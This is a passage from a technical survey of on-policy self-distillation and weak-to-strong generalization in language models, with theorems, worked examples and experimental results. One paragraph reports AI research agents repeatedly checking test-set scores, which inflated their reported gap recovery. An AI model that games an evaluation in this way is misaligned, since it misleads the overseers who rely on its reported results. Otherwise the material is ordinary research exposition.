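| Thinking | Another problem's | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Not thinking | Correct | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Not thinking | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| Not thinking | Another problem's | 19.1% | 64.9% |

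The large gains in direct answering came from the teacher's thinking mode. Showing the teacher the correct solution helped no more than showing it an irrelevant one. Students of thinking teachers also began to write answers that resembled thinking. These answers were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as the original model's, and many contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. The gains in thinking mode are too small to tell the teachers apart, and they may be inflated because each student's best checkpoint was chosen using the test problems.

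Qiu and Agarwal also found that students answering directly scored higher when their thinking teacher had no solution than when it had one, by 15 points for a 4B model and 9 for an 8B model. But Zhang and colleagues found that, for SmolLM3-3B, giving the teacher a full reasoning trace added 2 points in thinking mode after 50 steps. By step 100, students trained with and without the trace had both fallen below the original model. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, similarly conclude that OPSD improves reasoning "only in narrow compatibility regimes".

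### Which way the updates point

If the informed teacher were close to π*, its updates should resemble policy gradients. Adhinarta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update and the GRPO gradient on new problems. A positive value means that a small enough step would raise the expected reward on those problems. On LiveCodeBench the values were:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
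|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.42 | +0.06 |

On mathematics, all 24 combinations of Qwen3 model and OPSD teacher had negative alignment values, from −0.21 to −0.07. GRPO with direct answering had positive values for all four models. The self-distillation updates varied very little between seeds, so noise does not explain their poor alignment.

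This is evidence against the assumption that the teacher approximates π*, but it does not predict how a whole training run turns out. For Qwen3-8B, the thinking teacher without a solution had a similarity of −0.16, yet its student's direct accuracy more than doubled. The calculation covers only a small first step, but by the end of training that student answered in a different style.

### Lost expressions of uncertainty

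The ideal policy π* makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, whether it is hesitant or confident. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has a strong preference for confident answers. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this by having a 7B reasoning model answer 100 mathematics problems with different amounts of help. They counted ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps":

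| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model had written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A student that copies the teacher's confident style does so without seeing the solution that justified it. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions lowered accuracy there by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

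To test whether losing the ten words lowers accuracy, they penalized those words during GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. The answers also got shorter, so accuracy may have fallen because the model checked and explored less, rather than because it lost the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that their teachers discouraged such words both where students improved and where they got worse, so the loss of these words cannot be the whole explanation.

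Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause harm, even when the teacher is a larger model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that distillation from a larger teacher improved thinking models, but adding privileged information to the teacher's prompt reversed the gains.

The variety of training problems also matters. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but with 512, the shortening began to hurt performance even on the training problems. A confident, compressed style may be enough for a small set of familiar problems, which would help explain SDPO's early success on LiveCodeBench.

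### Information that does help

The clearest successes involve facts missing from the student's original training data. Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that occurred after that data ended. The original model answered none of the questions about these disasters correctly. Self-distillation with the articles in the teacher's prompt raised accuracy to 89%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning scored 80%.

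For reasoning, feedback that follows the student's steps may work better than a complete solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, had a separate model copy the student's correct steps word for word and rewrite the wrong ones. When the teacher was given a reference solution instead, it assigned lower probabilities to tokens throughout the student's answer, even when the answer was correct, because the solution used different wording and methods. When it was given the step-by-step feedback, it differed from the student mainly around the errors.

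Average accuracy on new problems was 35.8% with step-by-step feedback, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on those same problems. The feedback came from a 32B model that saw the reference solution, while the student had 1.7B parameters, so this was not purely self-teaching. The teachers also used thinking mode and the students did not, which may explain much of the lead that both kinds of feedback had over GRPO, but not the difference between the two.

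Another remedy is to cancel the change in style. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, used one teacher with a correct solution and another with an incorrect one. The signal for each token is

½ · log(probability with the correct solution / probability with the incorrect solution)

If both solutions make the teacher equally confident and concise, that preference cancels out, leaving the difference due to correctness. This correction improved reasoning in three settings, including one with a model already in thinking mode, and kept answer length stable. Self-distillation can therefore improve reasoning without GRPO, at least with this correction.

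*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar contrast with four other controls, including a slowly changing teacher and limits on very large token losses. It raised a 7B model's average over six benchmarks by 5.4 points, while OPSD raised it by 0.3. The largest gain was 16 points on tool use, where the teacher saw reference tool calls.

### Sharpening without extra information

A model can also train on its own answers without extra information. If it trains on samples from its own distribution, the first update is zero on average, for the same reason that the log Z term drops out above. The model can improve only if training favours some answers over others.

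*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes such training as *sharpening*, which shifts a model towards the answers in which it is most confident. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives five different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Training it to always give its most likely answer would raise its accuracy from 50% to 100%, but if its most likely answer were wrong, accuracy would fall to zero. Sharpening works when the answers a model is more confident in tend to be better, much as averaging noisy labels works when the correct label is the most common.

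The model in this example already has the knowledge it needs but does not reliably use it. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not necessarily produce the most likely whole answer, so finding that answer can take too much computation when answers are long. Training can make such answers easier to generate. This could explain how a model improves without new information, but the lack of new information also limits what it can learn.

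If training works by sharpening, it should mostly help with problems the model can already sometimes solve. Qiu and Agarwal found this even though their teachers had solutions. Training made correct answers more frequent on such problems but did not reliably enable the student to solve new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gains on competition problems came mostly from problems that the original model solved in some but not all of its twelve attempts.

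Selecting correct answers does not guarantee a gain either. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, accuracy rose on one of four benchmarks and fell slightly on the other three. Fine-tuning on solution-guided answers gave much worse results.

Other results show gains beyond sharpening. If training only made existing answers more frequent, the original model should catch up when both models get many attempts at each problem. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student, which had learned from demonstrations, kept its advantage with up to 128 attempts. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO, one problem at a time, to programming problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. With error messages as feedback, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the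 same chance of finding a solution. Unlike sharpening, it could learn from failed attempts before the model had produced any correct answer.

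## Theorems about a student much larger than its teacher

Like any model, a small teacher makes errors because of noise in its training labels. It may also lack the capacity to represent the right answer, however much data it has. A much larger student can often represent both the right answer and the teacher's wrong one, but it is usually trained only on the teacher's labels, so nothing in its training data distinguishes the two.

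*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a student outperforms a much smaller teacher. The name comes from experiments in which GPT-4 learned from labels produced by the much smaller GPT-2. Any theorem about this effect has to identify what stops the student from copying its teacher exactly.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its teacher. Let g be the true function, w the teacher's function and V the set of functions the student can represent. Training on the teacher's labels gives the student s, the member of V closest to w. With E for the average over all inputs, expanding the square of w − g = (w − s) + (s − g) gives

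E(w − g)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − g)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − g)]

The proof only has to show that the last term is not negative. It assumes that V contains g and is *convex*, meaning that V also contains every function on the straight line between any two of its members. The student could therefore have moved a fraction t of the way from s towards g, which would have changed its squared distance from w by

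2tE[(w − s)(s − g)] + t²E(g − s)²

This change cannot be negative, because s is already the closest member of V. When t is tiny the second term is negligible, so the first cannot be negative either. Dropping it from the expansion leaves

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the *misfit* E(w − s)² is the average squared difference between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

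For a student that trains only a linear layer on fixed features, the last term is zero, because the student could also have moved away from g. Its error is therefore exactly 0.15. The student copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and does not inherit the rest. It needs enough capacity to represent the truth, but any more can only reduce the misfit, and a student that can represent w itself has no guaranteed gain.

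The inequality assumes squared error and a student that finds the best fit over all possible inputs. Fine-tuning a whole network generally breaks the convexity assumption. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that is trained on n examples and can only get within a squared distance ε of the truth. This version adds error terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4). With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, each term is 0.1 times an unspecified constant, which could easily exceed the misfit of 0.05 in the example.

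Charikar and colleagues ran simulations in which the student's features came from an eight-layer network and the teacher's from a two-layer one, and the gain closely matched the misfit. When they swapped the networks, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy, because the student could no longer represent the true function. The two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one when pretraining data was much scarcer, so size alone did not determine which network was stronger.

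They also predicted properties of molecules, using a 12-layer pretrained network as the student and eight two-layer networks as teachers. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, student errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and each exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. The errors predicted by the simple inequality were therefore too low, as the extra error terms allow, but the inequality still identified the best of the eight students.

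*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to a wider family of losses. For classification with cross-entropy, the misfit becomes a KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions.

### Penalties and early stopping

A student that could represent its teacher's function may still fail to copy it if a penalty or a short training time holds it back. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a ridge penalty is enough. Their student learns from the teacher's predictions on new inputs, and the inputs vary equally in every direction. With the squared error averaged over the examples and true coefficients of length 1, the teacher's best penalty is

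λ* = noise variance × number of features / number of teacher's examples

A student never outperforms a teacher that has this penalty or a larger one. If the teacher's penalty is smaller and the student has more inputs than features, the student outperforms the teacher whenever its own penalty is positive and sufficiently small.

For example, with 500 features, 2,000 training examples for the teacher and a noise variance of 1, λ* = 0.25. A teacher trained with no penalty has an error of 0.333 beyond the unavoidable noise. A student with unlimited inputs and penalty λ multiplies all the teacher's coefficients by 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/3, this factor is 0.75 and the student's error is 0.25, close to the best-tuned teacher's 0.236.

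A student with fewer inputs than features loses some of what the teacher learned, so the teacher must be worse tuned for the student to outperform it. In one of Moniri and Hassani's simulations, the student had 416 inputs and the noise variance was 4, which makes λ* = 1. Their error formula implies that the student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33 and the student's is in an intermediate range. Teacher and student have the same features, so this result, like the earlier ridge results, is about tuning rather than size.

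*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a student with many more hidden units than its teacher. Both are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher fits the target function as well as its units allow, so all of its error comes from having too few units.

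Suppose the teacher's error is 0.10, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. Because the teacher is a best fit, its function must equal 0.9 times the truth plus unrelated content with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the truth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the unrelated content contributes the other 0.09. A student that removed all the unrelated content would have an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's.

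Early stopping can come close to this if the truth lies along the student's strong directions and the unrelated content along its weak ones. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the earlier formula for gradient descent, 1 − e^(−dt), gives these errors for the student:

| Training time | Kept of the strong direction | Kept of the weak directions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
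| 0.5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can fall to roughly the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49 for ReLU networks and 2 for linear networks. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of about 0.001 in a ReLU network and 0.0001 in a linear one. They also proved that the gain is limited, because the student's error is always at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. An early-stopped student can only shrink components of the teacher's function, so it recovers very little of the true function that the teacher missed.

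Two papers from 2026 refine this account. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* proves that students can attain the squared error, but that the gain is smaller or only a constant factor for some mixed targets. *What Makes a Strong Model?* analyses linear regression and reaches a similar conclusion about early stopping. In its theorem, the student that outperforms its teacher is deliberately made weaker in one respect, such as training for fewer steps, and this limitation filters out the teacher's noise in the weak directions.

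The ceiling applies to squared error and implies little about classification accuracy. If every prediction is a tenth of the true value, the squared error is 0.81, but every prediction still has the right sign and is therefore classified correctly. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, by Wu and Sahai, finds a setting in which the student can succeed even when the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Under other conditions in the same setting, the student does no better than guessing.

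### Which features the teacher should pass on

A large student with few examples shrinks its labels even without a penalty. Of the many functions that fit the examples exactly, the one with the smallest coefficients keeps only a fraction of the signal along each direction, and that fraction is lowest for the weak directions. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best teacher for such a student gives labels that differ from the true ones.

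Whatever signal the student fails to learn disturbs its other coefficients, much as label noise would. A number Ω between 0 and 1, which depends on the inputs and the number of examples, measures the strength of this disturbance. The best teacher multiplies the true coefficient along each direction by

s / (s² + (1 − s)² · Ω/(1 − Ω))

With Ω = 0.5, three directions come out as follows. The errors are multiples of the error from ignoring the direction completely:

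| Fraction s the student keeps | Best teacher's multiplier | Error if the teacher uses the true coefficient | Error if the teacher drops the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.62 | 1 |

The best teacher gives strong features more than their true weight, to compensate for the student's shrinkage, and gives weak features less. If it can only keep or drop each feature, it should drop the weak ones. A teacher that lacks the weak features can therefore be more useful than perfect labels. The fewer examples the student has, the more features the teacher should drop.

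This theorem describes the best possible teacher, which can't be constructed without knowing the true coefficients. A small model trained on real data might leave out the wrong features. Ildiz and colleagues also found that in a standard model where the eigenvalues decay as a power law, the best teacher lowers the student's error but does not change its *scaling law*, the rate at which error falls as the number of examples grows.

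*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student can achieve a better scaling law than its teacher. This does not contradict the result of Ildiz and colleagues, who compare the student with the same model trained on true labels rather than with the teacher. When variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitable student can always improve on the teacher's rate. It can even reach the best possible rate when the teacher's variance does not fall with more data.

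The shrinkage that comes from having few examples can also help when the teacher is an ordinary trained model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student have the same features and neither has a penalty, so they differ only in their data. The student can still outperform the teacher because it has too few teacher-labelled inputs to copy it exactly. But this depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in every direction, Moniri and Hassani's formula implies that such a student outperforms its teacher only when the teacher is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

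### Errors in features the student does not use

A teacher's errors may also depend on features the student does not have. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand. One model might use the logo, which is simple, and another the car's overall design, which is complex. Label noise causes a teacher that uses the design to make random errors that depend on the design's details. These errors are nearly independent of the features of a student that uses only logos, so they average out over many cars.

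In their theory, the teacher's features span d_w dimensions, the student's span d_s, and the two overlap in d_o. The teacher trains on n noisy labels and then labels N new inputs for the student. Neither model has a penalty. In units of the noise variance, the teacher's variance is about d_w/n and the student's is

d_o/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_o)/n

The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the shared dimensions. Elsewhere it reduces the variance by a factor of d_s/N. With d_w = 100, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the teacher's variance is 0.1, and four possible students have these variances:

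| Student's dimensions | Shared with the teacher | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.100 |

The last student has all the teacher's features and others, and it gains nothing. The misfit argument applies again, with a correction for the finite number of inputs. The student does not inherit the part of the teacher's error that its own features cannot express.

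Dong and colleagues call a model stronger if it can represent the task in fewer dimensions, however many parameters it has. They cite evidence that better pretrained language models need fewer dimensions for a new task. They also assume that both models can represent the task almost perfectly, so nearly all of the teacher's error comes from label noise. The theorem therefore leaves out the errors a teacher makes because it is small.

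A pretrained student can make up for some of those errors with knowledge of its own. Moniri and Hassani analysed a ridge student with a lighter penalty along one direction learned in pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the truth, the student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher.

They also studied two-layer networks that learn features. The target has an easy component, specific to the task, and a hard one that many tasks share, such as a language's vocabulary and general logical reasoning. In one step of gradient descent, the small teacher network learns only the easy component. A student that starts with the hard component can learn the easy one from the teacher's labels, so it has both after a single step. Training for much longer could erase the hard component, which the teacher's labels lack. The theorem shows that the student's weights point towards both components,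 but it doesn't bound the student's error.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes how a two-layer convolutional student with ReLU units learns features while training on labels from a linear convolutional teacher. The data contain signals of varying difficulty.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

The theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) requires that examples the teacher labels wrongly have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. Neighbours might be paraphrases of the same text. The theorem makes no assumption about where the teacher's errors come from.

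A teacher labels ten positive film reviews and wrongly marks two of them, A and B, as negative. Reviews that paraphrase each other are linked. A is linked to four of the correctly labelled reviews and B to the other four, which makes two clusters of five. A student that always gives linked reviews the same label must give each cluster a single label. Labelling a cluster positive contradicts one of the teacher's labels, and labelling it negative contradicts four. The student therefore fits the teacher's labels most closely by labelling both clusters positive, which corrects both errors.

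The theorem measures the links by an *expansion* c. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student also gets right. If the group contains a fraction u of all the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours must include at least a fraction cu of the wrongly labelled ones. In the example c is 1, since each cluster has half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones. Let α be the teacher's error rate, below one half, and m the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a student that never separates neighbours, Lang and colleagues proved that

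student's error ≤ (m − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

Here α = 0.2. The bound turns out to be exact for three possible students:

| Links | Student | c | m | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of five | Calls both clusters positive | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters of five | Calls one cluster negative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B linked only to each other | Calls A and B negative | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

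In the last row, the student gives all linked reviews the same label but still copies both of the teacher's errors, because no correctly labelled review is linked to the two mislabelled ones. The value for c = 0 is the teacher's error rate plus the disagreement, which bounds the error rate of any student.

Earlier theorems of this kind required the student to give most examples the same label as all their neighbours. Lang and colleagues also proved a version that requires agreement with only most neighbours, provided that the expansion does not depend on a few links.

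They tested the theory on film reviews from IMDB. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse held, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. To estimate the expansion, they generated paraphrases with language models. These are the worst results from five training runs, for reviews that the rule labelled:

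| True class | Estimated expansion | Teacher's error | Disagreement with the teacher | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews and added a few on positive ones, and the bound distinguished the two cases. On reviews that the rule could not label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, so it had learned more than the two words. The bounds in the table are estimates because finding the group with the fewest links is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues searched for it with a heuristic, which may have overestimated the expansion.

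### A student that can copy the rule

The same film reviews provide a case in which every one of these mechanisms can fail. Lang and colleagues describe a student that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches the teacher on every labelled review, including the third of positive reviews that the teacher gets wrong. The theorems rely on different obstacles to copying, and this student can avoid all of them:

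| Theorem | Source of the teacher's error | Obstacle to copying it | Why the obstacle fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Any | The student cannot represent part of the error | The student can represent the whole rule, so the misfit is zero |
| Moniri and Hassani (plain ridge) | Label noise and too small a penalty | The student's penalty | Shrinking both weights equally changes no classification |
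| Medvedev and colleagues | Too few features | Early stopping | If the two words are strong directions for the student, it learns them first |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Chosen to suit the student | Too few examples to learn weak features | With enough reviews, the student recovers the rule exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Label noise | The student uses other features | The student uses the same two words, and the errors are not random |
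| Lang and colleagues | Any, if under half of each class is wrong | Neighbours get the same label | A paraphrase that replaces "horrible" changes the student's prediction |

More unlabelled reviews would not help this student, because the rule makes the same kind of mistake on all of them. A penalty could help if it spread the weight over other words that tend to appear in the same reviews, such as "dull" or "moving", and if those words indicated the right answer in the reviews where the rule is wrong.

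## Which mechanisms still work in networks when the teacher is much smaller

A student that only adds up word weights learns everything it can about films from its teacher's labels. A large language model usually already has features from pretraining that separate favourable writing from unfavourable. The experiments that introduced the term "weak-to-strong generalization" used students of this kind.

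Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of a dataset with its true labels and used it to label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels alone. Another copy of the larger model learned from true labels, to show what the student could have achieved. They reported the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

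(student − teacher) / (large model trained on true labels − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the label-trained model's is 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
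|---|---|---|
| 22 text-classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | Share falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

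Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination, but the teachers did not always help. On chess, some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Early stopping and the confidence loss

When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the chatbot task, the fall began well before the student finished its first pass through the data. The student was learning to predict the teacher's mistakes. It could not have been memorizing individual labels, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

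On the text datasets, stopping training at the step with the highest true accuracy raised the share recovered by 15 points compared with training to the end. Finding that step requires true labels. Stopping instead when the student best matched held-out labels from the teacher raised it by only about 5 points.

Burns and colleagues also tried a *confidence loss*, which replaces the teacher's label with the target

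ξ · (teacher's probability) + (1 − ξ) · (student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1)

For the largest students, the weight on the teacher's prediction, ξ, falls from 1 to 0.25 over the first fifth of training. If the teacher then gives a positive label a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1, the target is 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.75 · 1 = 0.85. This is above the student's 0.8, so the student moves further from its teacher. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half of each batch counts as positive, which works only if the class proportions are known.

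With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median share recovered on the text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students. Dong and colleagues' method for noisy labels works similarly but uses the original labels in place of the teacher's.

### Where the result stands now

Later experiments with open models have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a research group, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. On 4 of 25 datasets every model was almost perfect, and on the other 21 the student outperformed its teacher. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. These are the average accuracies:

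| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Same model trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The student recovered 46% of the gap between these averages, similar to the original results.

The confidence loss has held up less well. In EleutherAI's experiments, it beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that its models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues also found little benefit.

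Students recover less of the gap on harder datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter model teach a 4-billion-parameter one to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 97% in five days. The agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects selecting methods that happened to score well on that set. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports a fairer test on new tasks, in which the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise.

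### Shrinkage and early stopping

Uneven shrinkage can help only if the student stops training before it fits the teacher's errors, or if something else prevents it from fitting them. The rise and fall in the student's accuracy during training is the best evidence that this happens with small teachers, and it matches the pattern in Medvedev and colleagues' theory of early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its error bounds that the student should not train for too long.

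Other ways of constraining the student have worked less well. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, dropout or low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how much each layer can change, though they did not fully tune these methods. EleutherAI ran two further rounds in which the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. These rounds gave no consistent gain, although extra rounds strengthen the shrinkage in kernel models.

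Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students, even though greater capacity should make copying easier. Pretraining could explain this if it strengthens the directions that matter for the task. Shrinkage would then depend as much on the student's pretraining as on regularization during training.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Burns and colleagues tested noise averaging by changing the kind of error in the labels while keeping their accuracy the same. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's frozen features, using a dataset of science questions. In one version, the labels came from a teacher that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the teacher. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as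 that teacher's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

A third version randomly flipped some of a restricted teacher's labels. The student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy but did not exceed it. Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of examples and a random sixth of its labels are flipped. The labels are then right 0.8 · 5/6 + 0.2 · 1/6 = 70% of the time. Averaging out the flips can bring the student back to 80%, but the teacher's own errors on the other 20% of examples follow a pattern that the student also learns.

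A student improves on its teacher much less when it can predict the teacher's errors. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the teacher's answer into every question. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

Real small models seem to make mostly systematic errors. A loss function designed for randomly wrong labels did no better than cross-entropy. EleutherAI also tried nearest-neighbour classifiers, which average the teacher's labels over similar examples. On most datasets, their accuracy fell steadily as the number of neighbours rose past 50. If the errors had been random, wider averaging should usually have helped, at least until it mixed examples that really differ.

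Lang and colleagues' theorem allows systematic errors as long as mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. Experiments related to this condition have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from training the student to give rephrased inputs the same label, and EleutherAI found none from removing the 10% of examples whose labels conflicted most with those of their neighbours. But one of the AI agents' methods, which keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the structure of the student's features, recovered 75% of the gap on chatbot preferences. That method combines four signals, so agreement between neighbours may not explain its success.

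Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers initially made different mistakes. The correlation between student-teacher similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Training on comparisons between a teacher's outputs may also reduce the effect of systematic errors, since mistakes common to both outputs would matter less. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trains the student on which of two answers is better, and reports that this can work even when the better answer is itself weak.

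### Features from the teacher or from pretraining

In the multi-view theory, the mechanism works only if the teacher has learned features that the student lacks. A much smaller teacher rarely has many such features, but it may have some because it trained on true labels that the student never saw.

Goel and colleagues looked for such knowledge by comparing each student with the same model trained on true labels. When the label-trained model got a test example wrong and the small teacher got it right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge from the teacher. However, a second model trained on true labels with a different random seed would also have got some of these examples right, and the student might have got some right before any fine-tuning. Without those comparisons, it is unclear how much of the 42.2% came from the teacher.

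Where the teacher was wrong and the label-trained model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It could not have got those answers by copying its teacher, so it must have used its own features. Burns and colleagues call this *elicitation*, meaning that the teacher's labels indicate which task to perform and the student performs it with abilities from pretraining.

Experiments with frozen features support elicitation, because a student whose features cannot change cannot acquire any from its teacher. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to label ImageNet photographs. The students were linear classifiers on top of networks that had learned from images without any labels:

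| Source of the student's features | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% |

AlexNet is the weaker network here but not always the smaller one, since it has more parameters than ResNet-50. One objection to the language-model results is that the models may have seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. That objection doesn't apply here, because these image networks had seen no class labels.

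A small teacher's labels can also reorganize features that the student already has. On some of the text datasets, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original large model's features averaged 72% accuracy. After the large model was fine-tuned on the small teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on true labels throughout. So fine-tuning on flawed labels made the right answers easier to separate. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory of this kind of elicitation for a two-layer student that starts with prior knowledge.

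Elicitation should fail when the student has little relevant knowledge, and Wen and colleagues' results fit this. Their second method relied heavily on the predictions the student made before fine-tuning. It recovered 75% of the gap in mathematics but made performance worse in coding, where those predictions were much poorer. They attribute the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 to a similar weakness, although they suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have drawn out more. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) relies on the student's knowledge even more directly. Its small model only criticizes the student's answers, and the student learns to answer as it would if the criticism were in its prompt.

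### The small teacher's probabilities

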